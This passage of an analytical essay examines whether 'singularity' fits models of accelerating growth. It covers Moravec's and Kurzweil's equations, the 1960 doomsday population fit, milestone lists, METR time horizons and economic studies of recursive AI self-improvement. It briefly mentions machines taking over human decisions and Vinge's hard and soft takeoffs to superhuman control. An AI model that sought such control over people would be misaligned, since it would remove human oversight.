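In both these equations and the 1996 doubling argument, computers help to build better computers, but they differ in how much this feedback yields. In Kurzweil's basic model, a given amount of computing adds a fixed amount of knowledge, which makes growth exponential. In Yudkowsky's, a given amount of research multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor, and faster computers do more research per year. The growth rate is then proportional to the square of the current speed, so speed diverges in finite time.

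In 2007 Yudkowsky complained about people who mash the schools together into "Singularity paste", but he had done the same in his own 1996 essay. There he extrapolated Moore's law to a date, as an advocate of accelerating change would, supposed that AIs would speed up their own research from then on, and declared the result incomprehensible.

Mixing the core claims is harmless by Yudkowsky's own standard, since they support each other. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, mixed them in May 2026 in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). He expected a proof of concept within a year or two in which a model trains its own successor from start to finish, and he thought that full automation of AI research would lead into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". Because he wrote "nearly", he did not make the strong event horizon claim, and his argument did not require any quantity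 to become infinite.

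## Which feedback assumptions produce a true singularity

In 1999 Hans Moravec and Kurzweil wrote to each other, copying Vinge, about how strong the feedback between knowledge and computers must be to produce a singularity. The answer depends on how much extra computing power each addition to knowledge brings.

### Moravec's model and Kurzweil's

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models two quantities, the world's knowledge W and the speed of computers V. It assumes that adding a fixed amount to W multiplies V by a fixed factor, so V = e^W in units chosen to avoid constants.

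If a constant number of people do the research at a steady pace, knowledge W grows linearly (dW/dt = 1, so W = t) and computer speed V grows exponentially (V = e^t). Moravec called this "a regular Moore's law".

Now suppose computers do all the research, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, dW/dt = V = e^W. Dividing both sides by e^W and integrating gives e^(−W) = −t, if we set the clock so that the constant of integration is zero and time counts up to zero from negative values. The solution is W = log(−1/t) and V = −1/t, so speed diverges at t = 0, along the same hyperbola as in Yudkowsky's 1996 doubling argument. Knowledge also diverges at t = 0, but so slowly that W is only 6.9 when V reaches 1,000.

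Moravec thought it most realistic to assume that people keep working steadily while computers gradually overtake them. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, and the solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which also diverges at t = 0. This curve exceeds the people-only exponential, e^t, by a fraction equal to V, so the two are almost the same for a long time. When computers contribute 1% as much research as people, speed is 1% above the old trend, yet the singularity is less than seven of the old doubling times away. When computers contribute as much as people, it is exactly one doubling time away. If speed used to double every two years, the singularity is about 13 years away in the first case and two years away in the second.

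Kurzweil kept the feedback loop but made V only proportional to W, which gives exponential growth. In "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", the appendix to his 2005 book, he justified this weaker link by saying that useful algorithms accumulate incrementally, as the modules of the brain did during evolution.

But Kurzweil also called his assumption conservative, because innovations usually multiply each other's effects. His examples include a better type of circuit and a processor that works on several instructions at once. Moravec had defended V = e^W with a similar example. If ten independent innovations each double a computer's speed, together they make it 1,024 times faster. In Kurzweil's model, ten equal additions to knowledge bring only ten equal additions to speed. Kurzweil's description of innovation therefore supports Moravec's assumption better than it supports Kurzweil's.

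Moravec nevertheless conceded that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a larger stock of knowledge may take more computation. He tried weaker links and still found a singularity. If computers do all the research and W starts at 0, W becomes infinite after one unit of time with V = e^W, after two units if the exponent is the square root of W, and after 24 if it is the fourth root. Growth became exponential only when Moravec weakened the link to V = W.

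He then started from Kurzweil's link and derived a singularity another way. Suppose that the power of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge, W. The world's total computing power is then W². If people still contribute at a steady rate, dW/dt = W² + 1, so W = tan(t), which diverges at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

Kurzweil gets a double exponential instead of a singularity only because he assumes that spending rises on a fixed schedule. This assumption is a serious problem for his argument. If people spend more because computing has become more cost-effective, as he says, then spending is part of the feedback loop. When spending is proportional to V, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W² and reaches a singularity.

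By 2005 Kurzweil accepted, in the appendix, that "even the modest" dW/dt = W² results in a singularity, as does any power of W above 1. But he rejected such equations because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with apparently finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far matched a double exponential. The first reason doesn't favour his equation, since a double exponential would also eventually outgrow any finite supply of matter and energy.

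Kurzweil also derived the double exponential in a new way, from the value of networks. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this was too high, because if the internet doubled in size, its value to him would increase but not double. He assumed that the value to each user is proportional to log n, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to n log n. Adding such a term to his model gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, which has a double exponential solution, whereas a term based on Metcalfe's n² would have produced a singularity.

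Kurzweil's observation about the internet does not settle the choice. If the internet's value to each user rose by only 7% with every doubling in the number of users, n, that value would be proportional to about n^0.1 and the network's total value to about n^1.1. A growth rule with that exponent also leads to a singularity.

### Feedback slightly stronger than linear

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found a formula that connects all the powers above 1. He wrote the growth rule as dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at t = 0. Setting n = 1 gives x², n = 10 gives x^1.1, and n = 100 gives x^1.01. The solution is

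x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n.

The quantity 1/x^(1/n) starts at 1 and falls at a constant rate of 1/n, so it reaches zero at t = n, where x diverges. This happens for every finite n, but as n grows, the power approaches 1 and the date of divergence moves later. In the limit the formula becomes e^t, and the singularity, as Moravec put it, "vanishes to infinitely far into the future".

| t | Exponential, dx/dt = x | n = 100, dx/dt = x^1.01 | n = 10, dx/dt = x^1.1 |
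| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.54 | 9.31 |
| 5 | 148 | 169 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 12,470 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 37,649 | no value |

The curve for n = 10 is less than 6% above the exponential at t = 1 but about seven times higher at t = 5. Someone with data only up to t = 1 would find the two even harder to tell apart than the 6% gap suggests, because they wouldn't know the true growth rate in advance. An exponential that grows 5% faster matches the n = 10 curve exactly at t = 0 and t = 1 and is never more than about 1.4% off in between. At t = 5, it would predict 194 instead of the actual 1,024.

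An exponent only slightly above 1 is enough to produce a singularity. Under dx/dt = x^1.1, each doubling takes about 6.7% less time than the one before, and under x^1.01 it takes about 0.7% less. If doubling times shrink by any fixed percentage, they add up to a finite total. A double exponential's doubling times shrink by a smaller and smaller percentage, and their total is infinite. For a quantity that initially grows at a rate of one doubling every two years, the singularity is about 29 years away under x^1.1 and about 289 years away under x^1.01.

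Moravec also used logarithms to look for growth rules between the exponential and the weakest of these powers. The table gives four, each starting from x = 1.

| Growth rule, dx/dt | Solution | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | e^t | always finite |
| x(1 + ln x) | e^(e^t − 1) | always finite |
| x(1 + ln x)^1.1 | e^((10/(10 − t))^10 − 1) | diverges at t = 10 |
| x(1 + ln x)² | e^(t/(1 − t)) | diverges at t = 1 |

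Kurzweil later derived the rule x(1 + ln x) from the value of networks. (He printed its solution, e^(e^t − 1), as e^(e^t).) The solution is finite at every date, but raising the rule's logarithmic factor to any power above 1 brings back the singularity. Moravec also found that multiplying the rule by a further factor, 1 + ln(1 + ln x), gives a triple exponential that is still finite, and the pattern seemed to him to continue with more layers. He wondered about the limit of this series, a rule "still barely faster than linear" but infinitesimally close to producing a singularity.

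A general test covers all these cases, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) applies a version of it to AI. Dividing each small increase in x by the growth rate at that size gives the time the increase takes. If these times, added up from the present value of x to infinity, have a finite total, x diverges after that much time. The test requires knowing the growth rule at every size up to infinity, which nobody can measure. If the growth rate were x² until x reached a million and proportional to x after that, growth would look hyperbolic until x reached a million, but x would never diverge.

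In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that returns over a finite period can't show whether a process will explode without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because more extreme growth over another range can always make up for slow growth over this one. A good fit to past data therefore can't show whether Kurzweil's double exponential or Moravec's hyperbola is right. The case for either must rest on reasons to expect a particular kind of feedback.

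### Whether real feedback could be this strong

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for CITP, Ed Felten said he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and he thought that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially. Moravec's equations may provide a theoretical basis, though they rest on guesses about how knowledge turns into computing power. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed Felten's second claim in the comments, pointing out that the human population's annual growth rate had risen from 0.001% to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and 1%. He agreed that growth rates cannot keep rising indefinitely.

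Felten made a better argument in his CITP post the next day. Computers had become exponentially faster over more than thirty years and chess algorithms had improved at a similar pace, but the best programs' Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, had risen in a nearly straight line. If designing machines is like chess, a machine's speed of improvement may be proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence would then grow like t log t. Between t = 1,000 and t = 10,000, it would rise about thirteenfold, compared with tenfold for linear growth. Felten admitted that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess, but he found it very plausible from his study of complexity theory, which concerns how much more a computer can do with greater resources.

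That possibility is enough to refute the claim that a singularity must follow once machines design machines. It also shifts the burden of proof, as Felten intended. Thorstad (2024) similarly argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on insufficiently supported growth assumptions. He disputes the prediction that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. That prediction doesn't require an infinity.

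In November 1999 Hal Finney told the Extropians list about Moravec's page of equations, and objected that diminishing returns would set in and that coordinating more computers and people would cause friction. Robin Hanson replied that, more seriously, such models ignored economics and tried to reinvent fifty years of research into economic growth. He wrote that anyone can write down equations with or without singularities, and that the best clues to the right ones come from the equations that have best explained growth so far.

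Hanson's example shows how economic growth could still lead to a singularity. He modeled the speed of growth as a product of several factors, such as capital, technology and population, each raised to a power below 1. Increasing one factor alone brings diminishing returns, but if the powers add up to more than 1, increasing all the factors together brings increasing returns.

In an invented example, the powers are 0.4 for machines, 0.3 for technology and 0.5 for labour. If machines and technology grow in proportion to output while labour is fixed, output grows at a speed proportional to its 0.7th power, which is slower than exponential growth. If machines can do the work of people, labour also grows in proportion to output, and the power rises to 1.2. By Moravec's formula, with n = 5, this produces a finite-time singularity. Hanson asked whether the factor that computers change is enough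 to raise the power above 1.

Economic models can therefore support Moravec's conclusion as well as undermine it. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviewed models ranging from conceptual sketches to detailed equations of economic growth, and found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. According to *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), finite-time singularities are generic when knowledge production has economies of scale. Economists usually treat such growth as unrealistic and therefore a defect of the model, but the abstract suggests that it could be a prediction. Both readings are reasonable, because the mathematics doesn't show whether knowledge production has economies of scale.

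Gregory Benford objected to Vinge that a resistive term removes any singularity, and added that such terms always exist. Some term will always remove the singularity, but a weak one only postpones it. Under dx/dt = x², a quantity that starts at 2 diverges at t = 0.5. Adding resistance in proportion to its size, as in dx/dt = x² − x, delays this to about t = 0.69. To prevent the divergence, resistance has to keep up with the feedback as x grows.

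Benford used "resistive term" to mean that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt the people who were pulling ahead. Michael Nielsen replied in a post of 7 September 1998 that such interruptions might be only temporary, and that a superintelligence might get round them. Benford also argued, more convincingly, that those who pass through the Singularity would still have to obey the laws of physics, which are a permanent source of resistance.

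### What a divergence means when there are limits

Physical limits rule out infinite computation, but the date of divergence is still meaningful. Under the earlier rule dx/dt = x² − 0.001x³, which has a ceiling of 1,000, a quantity that starts at 1 reaches 10 at about t = 0.90 and 500 at about t = 1.005. Without the resistive term, it would diverge at t = 1. The simpler equation therefore gives the time of the steep rise almost exactly, and is wrong only about what follows, when the quantity levels off near 1,000 instead of diverging.

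If the limit is 3 instead of 1,000, the same equation is a bad guide, because the quantity is only about 2 at t = 1 and then rises slowly towards 3. How informative a model's divergence is about the world therefore depends on how far the limits lie above the present level.

Growth is also limited by the time each trip round the feedback loop takes. An equation such as dx/dt = x² assumes that every improvement helps at once, but researchers, human or not, have to design, build and test a new machine before they can use it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that growth cannot be singular unless this delay rapidly approaches zero.

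Suppose each generation takes a month and increases ability by the square of its current level. An ability of 2 becomes 6 after one month, 42 after two, 1,806 after three, about 3.3 million after four and more than ten trillion after five. This growth is much faster than exponential, but ability remains finite every month. If the same feedback worked continuously, ability would diverge after half a month. Ord thinks people have neglected growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote. He also warns that self-improvement could make AI research dangerously fast even if it only sped the work up linearly.

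*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a similar delay. In this model, a small advance grows through feedback if the gain from one trip round the loop is above 1, as neutrons multiply in a reactor. Near that threshold, growth can be slow. Even when development is very fast, the delay limits the advance's growth rate to the logarithm of the gain, divided by the delay. With a gain of 2 and a delay of three months, the advance at most doubles every three months. Rapid growth alone is not evidence of a gain above 1, and such a gain does not by itself imply that capability will keep growing indefinitely.

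### The scale for intelligence

Moravec's equations measure progress by knowledge and by computer speed. When people do all the research, knowledge grows linearly and speed grows exponentially, although both describe the same progress. Whether intelligence grows exponentially therefore depends on whether it is more like knowledge or more like speed.

Felten's chess example shows that whether progress looks exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. In the Elo system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% of the points. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) describes another system, ExpElo, which exponentiates the ratings and compares players by ratio instead of difference. Both systems make the same predictions, but chess programs improved linearly in Elo and exponentially in ExpElo. Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had chosen it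 long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that each span the same number of Elo points.

A commenter, Sami Liedes, answered that the only real information is which player is better, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten agreed that this was arguably correct for chess but thought that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. If Liedes is right, Felten's argument that machine design might be like chess is much weaker, because it compares an exponential input with a linear output, and the output is linear only when measured in Elo ratings.

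A divergence is much less sensitive to this choice. When computers do all the research in Moravec's model, W is the logarithm of V, yet both become infinite at t = 0. The logarithm or exponential of a growing quantity becomes infinite exactly when the quantity does, so taking either one cannot create or remove a singularity. A ceiling on one scale is also a ceiling on the other. Felten cited an estimate that perfect play would have an Elo rating of about 3,600, and no program can exceed perfect play in ExpElo either.

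Other changes of scale can remove a singularity. If a player's strength, measured as a ratio to a fixed opponent's, followed 1/(1 − t), the player's expected score against that opponent would be 1/(2 − t). This is 50% at t = 0, 67% at t = 0.5 and 91% at t = 0.9. The score would rise smoothly to 100% at t = 1, and someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to suspect that the player's strength had become infinite.

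A change of scale can also create a singularity. If a system's error rate starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point a year, the average number of tasks per error is 10 at the start, 20 after five years and 100 after nine, and it diverges after ten. This is a finite-time singularity in the strict sense, but it means only that the system has stopped making mistakes.

The usefulness of such a system can follow yet another curve. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* models an AI whose error rate falls smoothly and exponentially, but people rely on it only once it makes fewer errors than they do. The value of the decisions is flat until that moment, then rises sharply and levels off. The corner where the rise begins is a singularity in the sense that the curve is not smooth there, although nothing becomes infinite.

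The same problem affects measurements of current AI. The research group METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares these horizons with a general capability index, the ECI. The index suggests linear progress, while the horizons curve upwards as if towards a singularity. The post attributes the curve to the scale, since a model's horizon grows roughly exponentially with its total score on METR's tasks. If horizons were proportional to ability, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been larger than all previous progress in AI.

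Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that time horizons are probably the wrong tool for detecting an intelligence explosion, because they can go to infinity while other measures of intelligence do not. A model that could complete at least half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite horizon. It might still make many mistakes, and its speed and knowledge would be finite.

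## Whether measured growth is exponential or faster

Asking whether "singularity" suits exponential growth assumes that the growth is exponential, but some of the data suggest it is faster. World population followed a hyperbola for many centuries, lists of historical milestones fit a hyperbola far better than an exponential, and one widely used measure of AI progress now doubles faster than it did a few years ago. A quantity that kept following a hyperbola would reach a finite-time singularity, so Kurzweil's word would be literally correct for it.

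### Population and the doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them with the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is practically the hyperbola 1/(T − t). The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026.

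The formula was based on a theory as well as a fit. Crowding slows the growth of most species because their members compete for food and space. Von Foerster's team supposed that people, who can communicate, cooperate against nature instead, so larger populations grow at a higher rate. Growth is then roughly proportional to N² instead of N, and the doubling time is always about half the time left before the date of divergence. The team calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted that date to within 300 years from the evidence of his day, and Napoleon to within 30.

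For early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, roughly 200 times the actual population. The table compares the formula's earlier values with the dates that *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives for each additional billion.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
| --- | --- | --- |
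| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| October 2026 | 1,700 | about 8.3 |

Writers disagree about when population left the curve, mainly because some look at its growth rate and others at its level. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970 and then fell, while the formula's rate reached 2.1% by 1980 and kept rising. But population was above the curve, so the curve took about two decades to catch up. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was ahead even in 1994, halfway between the original article and its doomsday. In the table, population falls below the curve between 1994 and 1999.

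The date is less certain than the close fit suggests. Von Foerster's team gave a margin of five and a half years, but that margin assumes the formula has the right form and the data are sound. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the formula, shows that a date around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

Johansen and Sornette, whose paper Vinge put on his 2005 reading list, ran into the same problem. Their simplest fit to United Nations figures up to 1998 diverges in 2078, with an exponent of about 1.9. They then added oscillations that speed up as the divergence date approaches, which cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the best-fit date to 2056. Refitting after adding or removing a few data points gave them a range of 2052 ± 10. Some improvement in the fit was to be expected, because the oscillations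 add three adjustable numbers and the data series is short.

They found a similar date in economic data. They fitted their curves to the logarithms of world output and share prices, so the quantities themselves would grow even faster than a hyperbola. Their curve for the Dow Jones index diverges from its trend of smooth growth in 2053. It reaches 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but the actual index did not close above 40,000 until May 2024.

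Johansen and Sornette use "singularity" for a feature of the equation that marks a change of regime in the world, not an infinite population. They argue that friction and the finite size of the Earth round it off. On this reading, the peak of 1970 was the start of the transition, since it came only 80 years before the predicted date, or about 4% of the period they studied. This interpretation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a slowdown at almost any time near the predicted date would count as the expected rounding.

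Their use of the word also covers curves that stay finite. One of their examples is the equation p = e^(tp), where p starts at 1 when t = 0. At t = 0.37, p has reached only 2.72, but its growth rate is infinite there, so the curve cannot continue smoothly. Vinge had this sort of loss of regularity in mind when he said that nothing need become infinite.

A series of ever faster exponentials can describe much the same accelerating history as a hyperbola. Johansen and Sornette report that Hanson modelled world economic output as the sum of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing over a hundred times faster than the one before. He also plotted the data assuming a divergence in 2050 and found a reasonably straight line with wiggles at the transitions. The two descriptions differ about the present, because growth keeps speeding up under the hyperbola but settles into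 the industrial exponential in Hanson's model.

A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Johansen and Sornette also describe, suggests why population grew hyperbolically and why it later stopped doing so. The model assumes that more people have more ideas, that better technology feeds more people, and that income per person stays at subsistence level. Under these assumptions, population growth is proportional to the square of population. But this holds only while people use extra output to raise more children. Once they have smaller families and higher incomes instead, ideas can keep accumulating without adding more people to have them.

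### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" charts count important events instead of people, and a statistical fit can estimate the date on which the events converge. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, an updated version of a 2018 article, made such a fit to the list of milestones that Kurzweil took from Modis. He converted the gap after each event into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones a year. The best formula for the rate was

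2.054 / (2029 − t),

which has a finite-time singularity in 2029. It accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data, compared with 28% for an exponential. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil printed a graph of a mathematical singularity a few pages after this chart without noticing that the two curves have the same shape.

Korotayev is right that the list is not exponential, but the exponential was a very weak alternative. Because it uses a single doubling time for all ten billion years, it puts milestones about 140,000 years apart today. The comparison leaves out the double exponential that Kurzweil fitted to computing.

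Critics usually object that the events in such lists are chosen by hand. Korotayev partly agrees, and writes that he has "lots of complaints" about how the milestones were described, selected and dated. He changed his mind about the lists' value because of a second one, 20 "biospheric revolutions" that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled without knowing of Modis's work. Panov relied mostly on Russian books and used none of Modis's sources. The two lists often differ in which events they treat as important, yet Korotayev got almost the same formula from Panov's, with a singularity in 2027.

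This makes it unlikely that either man adjusted his events to suit a curve, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias. Both were deciding at the start of this century which recent events belonged on the same list as the origin of life. If people generally remember the recent past in finer detail, as Schmidhuber suggested, two independent lists would be skewed in the same way. The estimated date of the singularity also depends on the method, since Panov's own calculation from his list put it in 2004.

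The formula can be tested against the years since Modis made his list. It implies five or six further milestones between 1995 and October 2026, each comparable to the Industrial Revolution or the discovery of DNA's structure, and a current rate of nearly one a year. The last three gaps in the list are 125, 50 and 45 years, so the acceleration had almost stopped by its final step. The lists are weak evidence because someone determined to find six more milestones could probably name them.

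Korotayev doesn't expect technology to explode in 2029 either. He regards the singularity as a sign of an inflection point, after which global development slows down, and he thinks the slowdown began some decades ago. His main evidence is that population followed the same kind of curve until the early 1970s. Kremer's model gives a reason to doubt that technology must slow down too. If machines can do research, society can once again turn extra output into extra researchers, this time by building computers instead of raising children.

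### Doubling times in AI

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for the data since 2024. A March 2026 correction by METR lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses that figure, and the UK AI Security Institute's "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026) gave 4.2 months for a version of the measure that requires an 80% success rate.

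A hyperbola would shorten the doubling time, but so would a single switch from one exponential to a faster one. On a hyperbola, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero on a definite date, whereas on a double exponential it shrinks by the same percentage every year and never reaches zero. The table gives the doubling time in months under each pattern, using hypothetical values of seven months in mid-2022 and four months in mid-2025.

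| Middle of | Switch between exponentials | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2025 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2026 | 4 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 2027 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 2028 | 4 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 2029 | 4 | 1.9 | 0 |

All three patterns fit the first two rows perfectly, because two numbers are enough to fix each curve. A hyperbola fitted to any two falling doubling times will diverge at some date, whether or not the growth is hyperbolic. That date is also very sensitive to the second doubling time. Changing it from four months to 89 days moves the date from 2029 to the middle of 2027.

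A third reading a year or two later could distinguish the patterns. So far the later readings don't suggest that the doubling time has kept falling below 89 days, but this is only weak evidence against a hyperbola because they use different data and partly a different success rate. Better evidence will be hard to get. METR (May 2026), in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level.

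The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, has been steadier. In "AI capabilities progress has sped up", Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its figures for September 2026 put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index therefore seems to have sped up once and then grown steadily.

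The straight line isn't conclusive, because it depends partly on the choice of scale. But if ability were about to diverge on the index's own scale, the number of points gained each year should be rising, and it isn't. The time horizons and the index are both compatible with AI having moved to a faster exponential around 2024.

### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Researchers can't use the curves to distinguish these patterns, so they have tried to measure the feedback directly. Forethought's 2025 report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considers a world in which AIs do all the research on AI software and the supply of computer chips is fixed. Better software then acts like a larger research staff, because the same chips do more work. But the easy improvements come first, so each new one takes more effort to find.

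Whether growth is exponential or faster depends on the return to research, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If the return is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is higher, growth is faster than exponential. With a return of 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 11% less time than the one before, so even an endless series of doublings would take a finite time. With a return of 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer. Forethought read the historical evidence as suggesting that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

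Estimates of the return are still very uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain that, when growth is steady, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Estimates of its growth in the studies they collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. If research effort triples every year, roughly in line with their figures for staff and chips, the return is between about 0.4 and 2.1.

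Cunningham and colleagues study today's partly automated research rather than a fully automated future. Better algorithms can speed up the search for further ones directly, and also by making AI models more capable researchers. Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects into an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If the elasticity is below 1, growth dies out unless people keep adding staff or chips. At exactly 1 growth is exponential, and above 1 it accelerates by itself. Studies of past software progress, including Forethought's, put the direct effect alone below 1, so acceleration can sustain itself only if the AI models' contribution to research raises the total above 1.

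They estimate that this would happen if each additional ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. AI engineers' reported gains suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents launched. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% per point and fourfold at 15%.

This puts the loop at about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. In the simplest version of the model, with constant elasticities and exponentially growing staff and chips, a loop of that strength makes algorithmic efficiency grow 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as it would without the loop. Growth would speed up as the loop took effect and then become exponential again, so feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still greatly shorten the doubling time.

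Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" rather than "singularity", and define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Neither Good nor the later Yudkowsky required that. Cunningham and colleagues also define a weaker condition, "self-sustaining acceleration". The double exponential that Kurzweil derived from the value of networks would meet this weaker condition, because its elasticity is always above 1, but the elasticity falls towards 1 too quickly for growth to reach infinity in finite time. Epoch AI still uses "singularity". *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* cites Epoch's July 2026 report "Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity".

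Even a true divergence in one part of AI research might barely affect the whole. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both use the same amount of compute at first, making that one infinitely efficient only halves the total. They call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where researchers can check an improvement with few resources.

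The 9% and 15% figures are rough. Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The paper also cites ample evidence that AI's contribution to research has been rising recently, so the loop could pass the threshold even though the present estimate is well below it.

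## Whether the word implies a sudden break

Many people who hear "singularity" expect a sudden break between the world before and after it. A break can mean at least four things: a jump in the level of some quantity, a jump in its growth rate, a rise to infinity at a finite date, or a loss of predictability while the curve stays smooth.

An invented example shows that each of these can happen without the others. An island's output starts at 1, reaches 2 after ten years, and undergoes one of four breaks in year 20:

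- **Level:** A shipment of machines that the islanders ordered years earlier arrives, and output rises tenfold overnight. It then goes on doubling every ten years, as before.
- **Growth rate:** A factory that builds machines opens on schedule. Output doesn't jump, but from that day it doubles every year.
- **Divergence:** Output follows the hyperbola 20/(20 − t) from the start.
- **Predictability:** Machines cleverer than the islanders take over every decision about what to make. Output keeps doubling every ten years, but nobody can say what it will consist of or who will get it.

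| Year | Level | Growth rate | Divergence | Predictability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.7 |
| Just before 20 | 4 | 4 | above any limit | 4 |
| Just after 20 | 40 | 4 | no value | 4 |
| 30 | 80 | 4,096 | no value | 8 |

The hyperbola doesn't jump before year 20, and its divergence need not surprise anyone. Its reciprocal falls in a straight line, so an islander who plotted the reciprocal could predict the date years in advance.

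The jump in level, the jump in growth rate and the divergence are all singularities in the mathematical sense, because in year 20 the curve has a gap, a corner or no finite value. The loss of predictability comes closest to what Vinge meant, but it is not a mathematical singularity, because its curve is an ordinary exponential with nothing special about year 20.

The next table applies these distinctions to the three authors. Yudkowsky has two rows because he dropped the divergence.

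| Author | What is singular | Does anything become infinite? | Is the change abrupt? | Can people predict the far side? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vinge | The arrival of superhuman intelligence, when the old models fail | No | Possibly; it could take days or decades | Less well than after earlier advances |
| Kurzweil | A period of growth too fast for unenhanced people to follow | No | No; it only looks vertical | Yes, with difficulty |
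| Yudkowsky in 1996 | The date on which computing speed diverges | Yes | It speeds up steadily over four years | No |
| Yudkowsky from 2007 | A feedback loop in which smarter minds make still smarter ones | No | Very probably | In outline, but not in detail |

### Vinge's hard and soft takeoffs

Vinge did not make suddenness part of his definition. In a note that he added to his 1993 essay in 2003, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes just a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. In his 2005 slides, Vinge shortened both. A hard takeoff now took perhaps less than 100 hours and came without obvious precursors, while a soft one took years, and people might even dispute when it began and ended. (A transition of six months fits neither term in either version.)

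The slides list Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Moravec's book *Robot* under soft takeoff, and Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" under hard takeoff. Vinge presented both kinds of takeoff as ways of passing through the Singularity, so he was willing to use the word for a change without a sudden break.

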